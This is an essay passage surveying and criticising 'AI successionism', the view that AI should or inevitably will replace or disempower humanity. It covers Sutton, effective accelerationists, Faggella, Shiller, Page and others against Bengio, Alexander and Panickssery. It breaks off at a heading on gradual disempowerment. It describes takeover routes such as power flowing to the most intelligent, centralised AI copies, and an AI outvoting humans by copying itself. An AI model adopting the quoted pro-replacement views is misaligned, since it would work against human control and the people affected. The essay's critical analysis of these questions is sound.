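A couple usually decides for themselves whether to have a child, and the child doesn't grow up to govern the neighbours without their agreement. With AI, a few companies decide and everyone else lives with the result. Torres wrote in October 2026 that almost none of the roughly 8.3 billion people on Earth want digital beings to take over. That claim is rhetorical, since nobody has asked them all, but the companies building AI haven't obtained their consent either.

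Sutton told Patel that any change should be "voluntary rather than imposed on people", and called this a very important point. This is hard to reconcile with his forecast that machines will gain power partly because humanity can't agree on how to run the world. If that happened, the change would be imposed on everyone who wanted to stop the machines. Sutton also says that most people already have little influence over nuclear weapons or even their own governments. This is true, but it is at least as good a reason to give people more influence as to accept that they will have none.

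### The argument from evolution

Sutton won the 2024 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, for his work on reinforcement learning, a method by which programs learn from trial and error which actions bring a reward. Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* names him as a distinguished member of a group that the author David A. Price calls the "cheerful apocalyptics", who don't mind if machines surpass us, whatever happens next. Sutton's main argument doesn't rest on kinship. He told Patel that it is "our choice" whether to see AIs as our offspring or to be horrified by them. He thinks they will succeed us either way, for four reasons:

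1. No government or organisation speaks for all of humanity, and there is no consensus about how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence, but will go on to superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that succession to digital intelligence, or to humans augmented by it, is inevitable. "Inevitable" is a strong word for a conclusion that depends on four separate claims. If each claim independently had a 90 percent chance of being true, the chance that all four were true would be about 66 percent (0.9⁴). A danger with that probability would deserve urgent attention, but it would be far from certain.

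The easiest of these claims to believe is that AI will surpass human intelligence. It is less clear that the lack of a world government rules out restraint, since many countries have outlawed human cloning without one. The claim about power is the most disputable. At the 2023 conference, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google objected to equating intelligence with dominance, and said history offers virtually no cases of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones.

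That reassurance holds only if we ignore other species. Obsolete's *Yoshua Bengio on Why AI Labs are "Playing Dice with Humanity's Future"* notes that humans have driven hundreds of species extinct, largely by accident. Sutton agreed with Agüera y Arcas and said he wanted to develop approaches that avoid dominance, but he can't take much comfort from this while also predicting that power will flow to whatever is most intelligent.

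#### From dust to designed things

Sutton places the forecast in a longer history, which he described to Patel in four stages from what he calls the point of view of the universe. The universe began as dust, which formed stars. The stars made planets, on which life could arise, and living things are now giving rise to designed things. He calls humans, animals and plants replicators because they can copy themselves without understanding how they work. People can have intelligent children, for example, without knowing how intelligence works. The makers of a designed mind would understand it and could therefore change it at will. Sutton thinks we should be proud to bring about this transition.

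Today's AI doesn't fit the idea of an age of design well. Yoshua Bengio, whose work on deep learning won him the same award as Sutton, explains in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* that engineers design how an AI learns but don't directly design its behaviour, so what it learns is complex and opaque to them. If he is right, people are producing minds they don't understand, much as parents do, and intelligence is not yet something they design.

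The sequence also contains no standard of value. Sutton chose the stages he finds interesting and put them in order of time. Physicists expect the stars to burn out eventually and leave the universe cold and dark. That stage would come later than any on his list, but coming later would not make it something to be proud of.

#### Where the forecast becomes a recommendation

Sutton moves from prediction to advice within one sentence in the summary of a talk he gave in Los Angeles in February 2026. *The future of AI* (Sutton, 2026) presents AI as a major stage in the universe's development that is bound to come next, "in which case it should be embraced", and recommends doing so with courage, pride and a spirit of adventure. According to the Shanghai government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025), he made the same move in a speech in Shanghai in September 2025, directly after listing his four claims.

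Sutton uses "in which case" to move from "this will happen" to "we should embrace it", but that step needs a further premise, that the outcome is good. Death is also inevitable, and most people admire those who face it with courage, but we don't take pride in death and we pay doctors to delay it.

He has some premises of that kind, though he seldom presents them as part of the argument. He told Patel that understanding intelligence would be a great success for science and the humanities, which have been trying to do so for thousands of years. He also said that he is open to change because he thinks the world is in a "pretty bad" state. Patel replied that a Russian in the 1900s might have been right to think the tsar was governing badly, but should still have asked what kind of change a revolution would bring before supporting it. Scientists would understand intelligence whether AI served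 people or replaced them, and being open to change is not a reason to prefer either future.

Sutton has also described the outcome of succession in ways that are hard to reconcile. NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* (2025) reports that he told an audience in Singapore in June 2025 that superintelligent agents would be an "unalloyed good" for the world. He told Patel that succession could turn out well, less well or badly. If succession can go badly, people have every reason to try to make it go well, and its inevitability settles much less than he suggests.

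### Effective accelerationism and the will of the universe

Effective accelerationists make a similar argument from physics rather than cosmic history. The pseudonymous Twitter user Beff Jezos announced the movement in May 2022, according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. Two months later, Jezos and bayeslord (2022) published the movement's main statement of principles, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*.

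Jezos and bayeslord begin with the physicist Jeremy England's idea of dissipative adaptation. Matter that receives energy from outside, such as a puddle in sunlight, may tend to arrange itself so that it absorbs more of that energy and disperses it as heat. They infer that the universe favours futures in which matter captures ever more free energy (energy able to do useful work). They see life as one result of this tendency, intelligence as another that works faster, and capitalism as a form of intelligence that directs resources to whatever helps civilisation grow. Their movement aims to follow the "will of the universe" by speeding up this process. It has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", so the argument doesn't depend on whether the intelligence that spreads to the stars is biological or artificial.

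#### What the physics supports

The essay *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* accepts England's mathematics and denies that it supports these conclusions. England built on a result by the physicist Gavin Crooks, which compares the probability of a process with the probability of the same process running backwards:

P(backwards) / P(forwards) = e^(−ΔS)

Here ΔS is the entropy, or disorder, that the forward process produces, in suitable units. Billiard balls on a table without friction produce no entropy, so the ratio is 1 and the shot could just as easily happen in reverse. On a real table, friction turns the motion into heat, so ΔS is enormous and nobody ever sees the balls roll back to where they started.

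England extended the result to compare two states a system might end up in. Which is more likely depends on how close each is to thermal equilibrium, how easily the change could be reversed, how much energy it disperses on average, and how much that amount varies between paths. Only the average amount dispersed clearly supports the accelerationist reading, and the other factors can outweigh it.

The essay's examples show how little follows from that one factor. Mercury absorbs roughly as much sunlight in total as the Earth and radiates it all back into space, but nothing lives there. A patch of soil with a tree on it turns sunlight into heat at about the same rate as a patch without one. England's theory applies to systems that receive energy from outside, and as far as anyone knows, the universe as a whole does not. A reader commenting on the essay quotes England's caution from 2015 that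 his idea should seem "too simple" to be true.

#### From what will happen to what is good

Even if the physics were entirely correct, it would not support the recommendation. The essay points out that infant death was also natural, and we were right not to accept it. A reader of the accelerationists' *Notes* imagined a doctor who won't treat a woman's cancer because the universe wills that the nutrients in her body return to the soil. The doctor could be right about the chemistry, but that would not justify refusing to treat her.

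Jezos does have a standard of value. *Notes* treats the spread of consciousness and intelligence as a goal. To defend him against the charge that he would welcome a murderous AI, *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* cites his view that a world with less consciousness would be worth less. That is a moral judgment that doesn't come from thermodynamics. It would count against an AI that killed everyone and left an empty planet, but not against one that replaced eight billion people with a larger number of conscious machines.

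The judgment also depends heavily on whether the machines are conscious. Jezos and bayeslord say there is no need to worry about unconscious "zombie" intelligence, because it would be at an evolutionary disadvantage. They offer no evidence for this. If they are wrong, following the will of the universe could fill it with machines that feel nothing, which would be a catastrophe by Jezos's own standard.

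They also argue that human civilisation would never have existed if every species in our past had been afraid of its evolutionary offshoots. We are glad that it exists, but an earlier species that foresaw us would have had good reason to worry, and our gratitude would not have been a reason for it to make way for us.

### Inevitability and agency

People who call an outcome inevitable usually also urge others to embrace it, speed it up or stop resisting it. If the outcome were fixed, this advice could not affect whether it happened. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* compares the accelerationists' appeal to nature with gravity. Someone thrown out of an aeroplane cannot choose whether to fall, so if people do have a choice about AI, no law of nature determines what they choose.

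Crawford treats fatalism as the opposite of agency, and so can't consistently accept that AI succession is certain. Believing in agency doesn't require thinking that people can prevent everything they dislike, and perhaps nobody could stop the world from learning how to build superintelligent machines. But someone who thinks that people have a large degree of control over their destiny must either deny that it is already settled who will rule afterwards or give up much of that belief.

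Sutton told Patel that we have limited control over humanity's distant future and should balance this by attending to our families and our own goals, which are much easier to control. He also thinks it "kind of aggressive" to insist that the future go one's own way, since others want something different and the result is conflict. This position is not plain fatalism, because it preserves a good deal of individual agency, but it gives up on collective agency. It might be wise advice if people could not influence humanity's common future, but whether they can is the point in dispute. If they can, those who attend only to their own lives leave that future for others to decide.

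Rifat's account of the 2023 conference suggests that even Sutton may not think everything is fixed. According to Rifat, the speakers agreed that technology can seem to advance inevitably, but that history is full of unforeseen downturns, so culture and individual decisions can matter.

### The danger of central control

Sutton's best argument concerns what people would have to do to prevent succession, and it doesn't depend on succession being inevitable. To stop everyone everywhere from building superintelligent AI, some authority would need the power to watch and restrict them, and it might abuse that power. NUS News quotes him as saying that "so many calls for safety are really calls for centralised control", and that these calls come from fear. He warns that central authorities can become authoritarian or impose too many rules. They can also divide parties who could have lived together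 peacefully, and Sutton regards cooperation as the source of everything good in the world. He would rather change the environment in which AIs develop so that cooperating is rational for them.

Jezos and bayeslord reach a similar conclusion from evolutionary theory. They cite the statistician Ronald Fisher's theorem that a population's average fitness improves faster when its members vary more in fitness. They argue that regulators suppress variety and rely on models of society that are far too simple to predict what their rules will do. This argument has some merit for economic policy, and many progress writers would agree with it. It is less comforting when applied to AI, because variety improves fitness only when the less fit lose out, and people might be the ones who do.

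A humanist should take Sutton's warning seriously, since a world government that enforced a permanent ban could be terrible for human freedom. But his remedy depends on power staying spread out, and his own forecast suggests it won't. He told Patel that an AI might send copies of itself around the world to learn and report back to a central mind, which he thought would be tremendously powerful. An AI that knew everything its thousands of copies had learned would be as centralised as any government.

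Bengio raises the same problem. He argues that negotiated agreements hold only when neither side can be confident of defeating the other, and that this balance might not last with superintelligent AI. When Europeans with far better technology invaded the Americas, the results were catastrophic for the weaker side. He too fears concentrated power, and wants to prevent any person, company or government from using AI to dominate everyone else. He and Sutton disagree mainly about whether cooperation can survive a large difference in strength.

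Bengio is less measured about successionism itself. In an interview with Obsolete, a journalist asked him about it and mentioned the Google co-founder Larry Page. Bengio named Sutton as someone who makes the same argument and said "it gives me the creeps". He called it "playing dice with humanity's future" and said it should be a crime to work towards AI that could overpower us and is self-interested by design. His proposal is narrower than a ban on advanced AI because it targets people who would set out to build an independent rival. He considers such people a small minority, but told CNBC, as Futurism reports, that people who would be happy to see machines replace humanity "can have a lot of power".

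Bengio also denies that fear drives him. In the talk *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, he says that "love, not fear" made him change course. He had known the arguments about AI risk for years without taking them very seriously, until he began to think about his children and his grandchild, who might not have a life in 10 or 20 years. Concern for one's descendants can evidently lead to the opposite conclusion from Hanson's when one is thinking of a particular child.

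### Heirs who began as people

Transhumanists propose that people become superintelligent heirs themselves rather than hand the world to strangers. Some would do this through genetic engineering or by connecting their brains to computers. Others hope for uploading, in which a computer copies the workings of a brain in such detail that the person's mind runs as a program.

Moravec wanted robot children, but he also wanted to explore the universe himself for a very long time. In *After Life* he admitted he was disappointed that machines might leave him "grandly upstaged". A long life would lose much of its point, he wrote, if people spent it listening to ultra-intelligent machines explain their discoveries in baby talk. He doubted that genetic engineering would be enough, because protein bodies survive only in a narrow temperature range and neurons switch slowly. In *Mind Children* he imagined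 a robot surgeon that replaces a conscious patient's brain with a computer simulation, one thin layer at a time. The patient is still thinking when the skull is empty.

If such an operation worked, it would answer several of the objections to mind children. The heir would have a human being's memories, loves and values, at least at first, and that person could choose whether to become the heir. But the patient may not survive the operation. If the program is only a copy, the patient has died and left behind something that resembles them, and uploading is another way of having mind children.

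Torres argued in October 2026 that the recent talk of "AI successionism" hides how much successionists have in common with many people who reject the idea. In Torres's account, successionists want autonomous machines to inherit the world, while many of their opponents want enhanced or uploaded humans to take over instead. Both groups want to create or become a new posthuman species and then let it replace humanity. Because news coverage has focused on the successionists, Torres thinks readers will wrongly conclude that they are the only people in Silicon Valley who want our species to give way. Torres expects the two groups to argue in public about which sort of replacement is best, without asking whether humanity should be replaced at all.

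The evidence for an overlap is good. Moravec held both views at once, and Sutton's forecast covers augmented humans as well as machines. Amii's *Richard Sutton’s AI Week Keynote* (2022) describes Sutton's goal as understanding intelligence well enough to "create (or become)" beings of greater intelligence. According to Konstantinou's *Move Fast and Kill All Humans*, the young Eliezer Yudkowsky, who now warns that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, set out to build digital beings that would replace us or merge with us.

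Torres's argument that the overlap shows a shared wish for extinction is weaker. Torres cites Altman, who has signed up with a company to have his brain digitised if he dies too soon, and Amodei, who writes that digital human minds "might someday help humanity transcend its physical limitations". Neither remark expresses a wish for ordinary people to disappear, and Torres concedes that Amodei would probably never express such a wish publicly. Some transhumanists want posthumans and ordinary people to live side by side, which Torres calls the coexistence view. Torres considers this hopelessly implausible, but being wrong about where their plans will lead doesn't mean they intend the result. Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* makes the related complaint that Torres's wider criticism of these movements centres on their wild thought experiments and what those might imply.

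For a humanist, the difference between humans who become posthuman and machines built from scratch matters most for the people who make the change, since they may keep what they value and can agree to become posthuman. It matters much less for everyone else. A woman who declines to upload while her neighbours become superintelligent could end up with as little say over the future as she would if the machines had taken charge.

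## Whether humans matter more than their replacements: the argument from impartial value

Even if machines were our children, or the next stage of evolution, a world run by them might not be a good one. Some people argue directly that it could be. They hold that happiness or consciousness is worth the same whoever has it, so a future full of happier or more conscious machines could be better than a future full of people. The argument has four steps:

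1. What makes a world good is the amount of consciousness, happiness, knowledge or some other good in it.
2. A being's species makes no difference to how much its share of that good is worth.
3. Artificial minds could have much more of it than human beings.
4. So a world of artificial minds could be better than a world of human beings.

The claim about species comes from debates about animals. *Science and Speciesism* credits the philosopher Peter Singer with popularising the word "speciesism", which he defined as "a prejudice or attitude of bias" in favour of one's own species. Critics of speciesism hold that comparable interests deserve equal consideration. By this reasoning, if a burn hurts a dog as much as a child, the dog's pain is just as bad, and so is the pain of any machine that can feel the same thing.

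Equal consideration alone doesn't support replacing anyone. A doctor who treats all her patients' pain as equally important won't let a gloomy patient die to free the bed for a cheerful one. The case for replacement also depends on the idea in the first step that what ultimately matters is how much good the world contains. On that view, a happier being can make up for the loss of a less happy one.

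Successionists don't have to maximise a single quantity. A commenter on *Alignment and succession*, an essay on the website LessWrong, pointed out that replacing every human with a copy of Claude 3 Opus, one of Anthropic's AI models, would be a form of successionism that doesn't involve increasing any quantity without limit. The argument's conclusion is only that a world of artificial minds could be better, which leaves open whether it is permissible to bring that world about.

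### Larry Page and Elon Musk

In the best-known use of the word in a dispute about AI, Google co-founder Larry Page called Elon Musk a "specieist", meaning someone who favours humans over the digital life of the future. *Ego, fear and money*, a New York Times investigation (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), places the quarrel at Musk's 44th birthday party in July 2015. Page said that humans would eventually merge with intelligent machines, and that one day many kinds of intelligence would compete for resources and the best would win. He used the word after Musk said that in that case the machines would destroy humanity.

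The reporters interviewed more than 80 people for the article, including two who attended the party, so Musk isn't the story's only source. But accounts of the date differ. Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk puts the argument at a birthday party in 2013, according to *How Elon Musk lost a friend over AI* (Thier, 2023). The two men may have argued more than once.

The most damning account of Page's view is also the least certain. It comes from Musk's testimony in April 2026, in his lawsuit against OpenAI, which he had co-founded. Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections* (2026) quotes him as saying that he asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and that Page said "that would be fine so long as artificial intelligence survives". *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Musk also told the court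 that OpenAI exists because Page called him a specieist. Musk was accusing OpenAI of betraying its mission to benefit humanity, so it helped his case to present the company's founding as a defence of our species. In the 2023 interviews that Thier quotes, he made the milder complaint that Page had been "cavalier" about the danger, which does not imply that Page would welcome human extinction. None of these reports includes a reply from Page.

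Even if Musk's account is accurate, Page's remarks are not a complete argument. Calling someone a specieist implies that digital beings deserve equal concern. But an intelligence could outcompete others for resources without being worth more than they are, just as a weed can take over a garden.

Musk defended humanity in two ways. Fox Business' *'I f----ing like humanity, dude'* summarises Isaacson's account, in which Musk called human consciousness a precious flicker of light in the universe that nobody should snuff out. If consciousness is what makes us precious, a conscious machine could be precious too, and Page might have agreed. Musk's other defence was that he was pro-human and liked humanity, which is plain loyalty and doesn't depend on any quality that machines could have more of. By October 2026, when he called humanity a "biological bootloader", he sounded closer to Page.

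### The worthy successor

Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, argues that people should try to create a "worthy successor", an AI so valuable that humanity should be willing to give way to it. In September 2025 he held an invitation-only symposium on the idea at the New York Academy of Sciences. The journalist Sigal Samuel attended and described it in *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (Vox, 2026).

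Faggella suggested that nothing in the universe may be rarer or more precious than consciousness, by which he meant the ability to have experiences and moral value. He compared it to a flame and humanity to the torch that carries it now. If an AI could carry the flame much further than we can, and have kinds of bliss and moral value that we can't imagine, he thought we should perhaps let it. A worthy successor would therefore have to be conscious and spread or deepen consciousness more than people could.

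Faggella also speaks of "potentia", which Shapiro (2026), in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, tentatively takes to mean the spark of life. Shapiro, who once believed something similar but now disagrees, reports that Faggella believes humanity has a duty to create a species better than itself and then make way for it. The difference between the two standards matters because a bacterium is alive but, as far as anyone knows, feels nothing. An AI that was vigorous and inventive but had no experiences might score well on potentia while putting out the flame.

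Faggella mocks the alternative as tying our moral aspirations "eternally to 23 chromosomes", but few humanists tie theirs to chromosomes. Humanists are attached to people and the lives they lead, and they don't value people with Down's syndrome any less for having an extra chromosome.

One keynote speaker, the former congressman Brad Carson, told the symposium that he wanted AI to be a tool for human flourishing. Faggella replied that Carson was "in probably the only room in the country" where most people disagreed. The guests included staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, as well as people from think tanks that influence American AI policy. Samuel concludes that the view is not fringe. Her evidence shows that it has reached influential places, but we can't infer from an invitation-only event how common it is there, and some guests may have come out of curiosity.

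Over drinks afterwards, a biologist told Samuel that people should merge with AI and then let it control its own evolution, though only a select group would make the transition. A researcher from a major AI company went further and said it would be okay if no humans survived. His reason was that developers had trained AI on human writing, so the human spirit would live on. This is the argument from inheritance again, and someone who cared only about the amount of consciousness in the universe would have no use for it. (Samuel could attend only on condition that she named no one except the keynote speakers, so readers can't check who these men were.)

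### Shiller's case for replacement

*In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, by the philosopher Derek Shiller, makes the argument much more carefully. It starts from two assumptions about technology. The first is that we will be able to create artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every way that matters morally, including the ability to fall in love, write novels and enjoy mathematics. The second is that it will be comparatively easy to leave out our worst traits. Evolution shaped us to survive rather than to live well, which is why we age, want things we can't have and treat each other cruelly. Shiller thinks our creations could be wise, caring and permanently healthy.

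Shiller adds the moral principle that we shouldn't benefit ourselves when the disadvantage to future generations would be far greater, even if our choice changes who will exist. He draws it from a puzzle about future people. Suppose that we go on burning coal and make the climate of 2200 much worse. Our choice of energy policy also affects who meets whom and when they have children, so most people alive in 2200 would never have existed if we had stopped. If their lives are still worth living, our choice hasn't left them worse off. Most of us still think that burning the coal would be wrong.

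He then argues that anyone who accepts this should also accept the Future Beneficence Principle, under which we should greatly improve the well-being of future generations when we can do so with comparatively little sacrifice, again even if this changes who exists. When each choice produces different people, no particular person's well-being goes up or down, so we can only choose between futures with higher or lower levels of well-being. Shiller sees no good reason to forbid choosing the lower level without also recommending the higher one.

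The last step of the argument is that resources are limited. Suppose a planet has 90 units of land and energy. A human life uses 10 units and has a well-being of 6, while an artificial life uses 3 units and has a well-being of 9. The planet could support nine people with a total well-being of 54, or 30 artificial minds with a total of 270. The numbers are invented, but whenever artificial lives are better and use fewer resources, every human life takes up resources that could have supported a better one. Shiller concludes that in that case we should "engineer the extinction of the human race" and use the resources for artificial minds.

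Shiller's proposal rules out force and suicide. He imagines each generation having fewer children than the one before, and the last people growing old among their artificial descendants. He calls replacement "the good and decent thing" for our species to do but doesn't claim that it is a strict duty, and he grants that a right to reproductive freedom may allow people to have natural children.

Shiller answers three objections:

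- **Imperfection may make life richer.** He agrees that overcoming obstacles can be good for us, but thinks it very unlikely that evolution gave us the ideal amount of misery. Designers could give artificial minds whatever limits did them the most good.
- **Medicine could improve humans instead.** He expects this to be harder than designing new minds from scratch, and humans would still need a lot of food and space.
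- **Humans add variety to the world.** He replies that artificial minds could be more varied than we are, and that a token number of people could live on in small communities if variety required it.

That last concession leads to disempowerment. The surviving communities would preserve the species, much as a nature reserve does, but other minds would control nearly everything outside them.

The argument also depends heavily on our losing comparatively little. Most parents would consider it a great loss if their children could never have children, however good the company was. If people are free to have natural children, a single community that kept doing so would prevent the extinction that Shiller recommends. So replacement would be both complete and voluntary only if almost everyone came to want it.

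Shiller's moral principle also goes further than the coal example supports. Someone could hold that we must not leave future people with bad lives, but needn't give up nearly everything we care about to make good lives superb. His best reply is that most policies have both good and bad effects on the distant future, so we could hardly justify any of them if the benefits didn't count. That is true, but the benefits could count without being enough to justify the end of the species.

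Shiller says sceptics can read the paper as a reason to reject one of its assumptions. They can doubt that artificial minds are possible or that we could recognise them, deny that anything could replace our value, or hold that we owe future generations little. He considers doubt about artificial minds very reasonable.

### Whether the successors would feel anything

If machines have no experiences, replacing people with them could destroy all the value it was meant to increase. Scott Alexander considers this danger in *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, by imagining two futures. In one, AIs live beside people for a while and then settle the galaxy, where they have political squabbles, build monuments and make art that we couldn't understand. In the other, an AI with no consciousness kills everyone and turns the galaxy into paperclips. Alexander could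 accept the first but regards the second as a catastrophe, so he asks what separates them.

Alexander's main condition for accepting AI successors is that they be conscious. If consciousness accompanies any sufficiently capable information processing, whatever outcompetes us will be conscious too, but if it requires a special arrangement that our brains happen to have, our successors could be brilliant and feel nothing. He would also be more willing to accept successors that were clearly separate individuals rather than parts of one hive mind. He hopes they would have art, philosophy and curiosity. Almost any AI would study physics because it is useful, but music may be an accident of how human brains developed, and strong optimisation for some other goal could remove it.

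Alexander doesn't expect merging with machines to save us by default. Surgeons could implant swords in people's arms, but nobody wants them to. For about ten years after the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess, a grandmaster working with a chess engine could beat an engine alone, but now the human adds nothing. He suspects that by the time people can truly merge with AI, the human part will be no help.

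The philosopher Alexandre Erler examines successors without consciousness in *AI Successors Worth Creating?*. He is replying to *Human Extinction and AI* (2024), in which Lavazza and Vilaça argue that humans have absolute intrinsic value and that we should preserve them from extinction. They propose AI successors only as a fallback, in case something like climate change or an incurable virus is about to kill everyone. Someone could therefore want AI successors without thinking them better than people.

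Erler grants that some good things, such as knowledge and achievement, might not depend on experience, but he doubts that they would be worth much without it. He suggests that few of us would choose to live extra years as a kind of sleepwalker, even if we unknowingly played the piano superbly. He also imagines a world of systems like AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which make endless advances in science and culture while no conscious being notices. He sees little value in such a world, though he thinks the case for successors would be much stronger if they were conscious.

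Most impartialists can accept all of this. Faggella requires consciousness and Shiller assumes it. Shiller adds that it is precarious to object only that machines can't be conscious, because a better understanding of minds might remove that objection.

An impartialist might even argue that we needn't be sure the machines will be conscious. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that they will be, and that a world of conscious machines would be worth 1,000 times as much as ours. The expected value of replacing us is then ten times the value of our world (0.01 × 1,000 = 10), so someone who went by expected value alone would accept a 99 percent chance of a universe in which nobody feels anything. But this calculation leaves out the option of waiting. If the future could last for millions of years, a century spent learning how consciousness works would take up a tiny fraction of it and could prevent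 an irreversible mistake. An impartialist therefore has good reason to be cautious, at least for now.

### Whether loyalty to humans needs a reason

Some opponents of succession don't base their case on whether humans or AIs have more consciousness. The British philosopher Bernard Williams defended a special concern for human beings in "The Human Prejudice", a lecture that critics still dispute. Williams thought that calling this concern a prejudice, like racism or sexism, is a deep mistake that involves trying to "project human attitudes onto the universe", as quoted in University of Oregon's *The Human Prejudice*.

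The universe doesn't care about anything, so any ranking of humans and machines is made by people, who are entitled to judge from a human point of view. Samuel similarly writes that value is always value to someone and that "we're valuable to us". The teaching notes *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)* give the example of a person trapped in a burning building. Hearing that a human being is trapped is enough to move us to help, and nobody first asks how intelligent or happy the person is.

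*A Sensible Speciesism?* (Grau 2016) defends Williams against Singer and the philosopher Julian Savulescu. Savulescu objects that Williams underestimates how closely speciesism resembles racism and ignores how arbitrary it is to care about species. He also objects that Williams relies on a disputed theory of reasons, according to which a person has a reason to do something only if it connects with what they already care about. If that theory is right, someone thoroughly committed to humanity may have no reason to step aside for AI, but if it is wrong, even that person might have one.

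The AI researcher Nina Panickssery reaches a similar position by comparing humanity to her family. In *Why I am not a successionist*, she accepts that it would be hard to justify a definition of value under which only biological humans counted, but says she simply prefers her own kind. She wouldn't have her relatives killed or sterilised so that smarter, kinder and happier people could take their place, and she thinks most people feel the same about humanity.

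Panickssery accepts very gradual change to humanity in which each generation comes from the last and endorses the next, as happened when apes evolved into us. She contrasts this with a story in which chimpanzees farm llamas for meat. The llamas eventually become clever and good, peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees and take over the planet. The llamas may be better than the chimpanzees, but the chimpanzees still have reason to object. Shiller's plan differs because people would choose it, but for Panickssery it would still end with somebody else's descendants replacing ours.

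Impartialists answer that preferences like Panickssery's have a bad record. Shiller says that attachment to our own existence leads to well-known biases in favour of our own sex, race or species. Impartialists also argue that having a natural preference doesn't mean one should act on it. One commenter on her post wrote that he was born with an urge to hurt people who oppose him, and that he works hard to suppress it.

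This is a serious reply, but like Hanson's complaint about enslaved AIs, it concerns how to treat minds that exist and isn't a reason to create them. Once conscious machines exist, loyalty to humans is a much weaker excuse for ignoring their suffering, just as loving one's own children doesn't justify hurting the neighbours'. Another reason to be careful about creating such machines is that if we may side with our own kind because it is ours, so may they, and they might be stronger.

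One of Panickssery's commenters would want to meet a successor before accepting it, but thought we might create beings who inspire more love in us than humans do. Panickssery's argument depends on what people prefer, so it would no longer support preserving humanity if their loyalties changed.

### Whether a better being may displace the living

Even if artificial minds would be better, people alive now could object to being replaced by them. Alexander imagines an alien fleet on its way to kill everyone and take the Earth's resources. The aliens are conscious individuals with hopes and dreams, and they are more advanced than we are. He bets that even Page would side with the humans.

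*Gorgons Visit Earth* (Speaking of Research, 2011) quotes the question that Williams thought was the only one left when malevolent aliens attack: "Which side are you on?" Alexander relies on rights to life, liberty and property, so his answer doesn't depend on taking sides. He argues that Native Americans who didn't want English colonists to wipe them out were not being racist, and that it wouldn't have mattered if the colonists had been happier or more learned. He adds that aliens who wanted to kill us would not be as superior as they thought. He would be most willing to accept replacement by AI if the AI didn't force it on us.

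Shiller agrees, which is why he rules out force. But an impartialist who cares only about total well-being can't treat rights as absolute. *The standard case for delaying AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that most disasters that could end humanity would also destroy civilisation, whereas AIs that killed or disempowered us could still build a civilisation across many galaxies, so not all future moral value would necessarily be lost. That is correct, but if only the total counts, the deaths of eight billion people matter very little compared with the value of such a civilisation, and many people would take that as evidence against counting only the total.

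An impartialist can avoid this result in two ways. One is to accept that rights limit how anyone may pursue the good. The other is to argue that killing people is a bad way to produce a better world, because minds that would do it, or would benefit from it without protest, are unlikely to be good. Neither response rules out a future in which humans give way voluntarily.

Even voluntary replacement could involve pressure. One of Panickssery's commenters thought that most people might eventually see having an unenhanced child as a kind of child abuse, because the child would suffer more than necessary. A government that agreed could ban ordinary births without thinking it was coercing anyone, though a couple who still wanted an ordinary baby would disagree.

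Another commenter suggested giving everything within a billion light years to people who want ordinary human lives, and the rest of the universe to people with grander ambitions. With so much room, replacing humanity seems unnecessary, except to someone who thinks every star should support as much well-being as possible. That person would regard even our share as waste, and Shiller's comparison of resources would apply to that share as well.

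### If artificial minds are persons

Humanists can also welcome artificial minds. The physicist David Deutsch, whose theory of progress centers on good explanations, holds that a person is any being that can create new explanatory knowledge, whatever it is made of. A machine with this ability would be a person, and a humanist who accepted the definition would have to care about that machine's life as well as ours.

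This doesn't lead straight to replacement, because Deutsch's test is a threshold. A mind that thinks a thousand times faster than ours would pass it, but we pass it too. Passing by a wide margin doesn't make anyone more of a person. Similarly, a country that gives immigrants the vote doesn't take it away from people born there, even if the immigrants are better educated. Faggella, by contrast, treats value as something one being can have far more of than another, which makes replacement look attractive.

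Humanity could still lose control of its future if artificial persons had equal rights. If 8.3 billion people shared a democracy with 83 billion artificial persons, humans would have about 9 percent of the votes. They could lose every election without anyone breaking a rule. Alexander's condition about individuals would then become a practical problem, because a program can be copied. If a million copies of one mind counted as a million voters, an AI could win an election by copying itself. But counting the copies as one voter might deny some real individuals a say.

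"Humanism" can therefore mean concern for the flourishing of human beings (a humanism of the species) or of all beings of a certain kind, of which humans are the only ones we have met (a humanism of persons). Until now the choice has made little practical difference, at least to people who set animals aside, as Crawford does. His own case for humanity draws on both, since he admires abilities that machines might share and also simply loves humanity.

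Both kinds of humanist would be horrified by unconscious machines that killed everyone, or by conscious ones that enslaved us. They would disagree if humanity ended peacefully and artificial minds flourished after it. A humanist of the species would see a total loss once the last human died, while a humanist of persons might mourn humanity as we mourn a great vanished civilisation and still think that its successors would take good care of the world.

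Humanists of the species and humanists of persons could also disagree about rule by artificial persons while humans are still alive. A humanist of the species would see it as a loss of collective agency, however fair the elections were. A humanist of persons could reply that the community still governs itself, though humans have become a minority in it. This would be little comfort to humans if the majority always outvoted them, but any permanent minority has the same complaint.

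A humanism based on the species also faces the difficulty of defining what counts as human. Samuel notes that our species has always been changing, and that farming reshaped our jaws. She criticises people who find value only in humans as they are now. Panickssery's emphasis on descent and consent handles this difficulty fairly well. It could include great-grandchildren with altered genes and exclude machines that did not start out as anyone's children. It might also include uploaded people, since Panickssery thinks a perfect simulation of her family and its descendants would perhaps be fine.

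A humanist may want artificial minds for the sake of people. Danaher, in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, argues that creating them could make our lives more meaningful, partly because much of what we do matters more to us if lives like ours will continue after we die. A scientist may work harder on a problem if she expects someone else to finish it, but she needn't want her successors to take over the laboratory while she is still using it.

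## Whether people could stay in charge of an AI-run economy

A humanist who wants artificial minds to work for people must assume that people will still be able to direct them. Crawford expects they will be. In their 2025 paper on gradual disempowerment, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues fear that people could permanently lose this ability even if every AI did as it was told. The two sides disagree mainly about what is likely to happen.

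### How people could lose power without a rebellion

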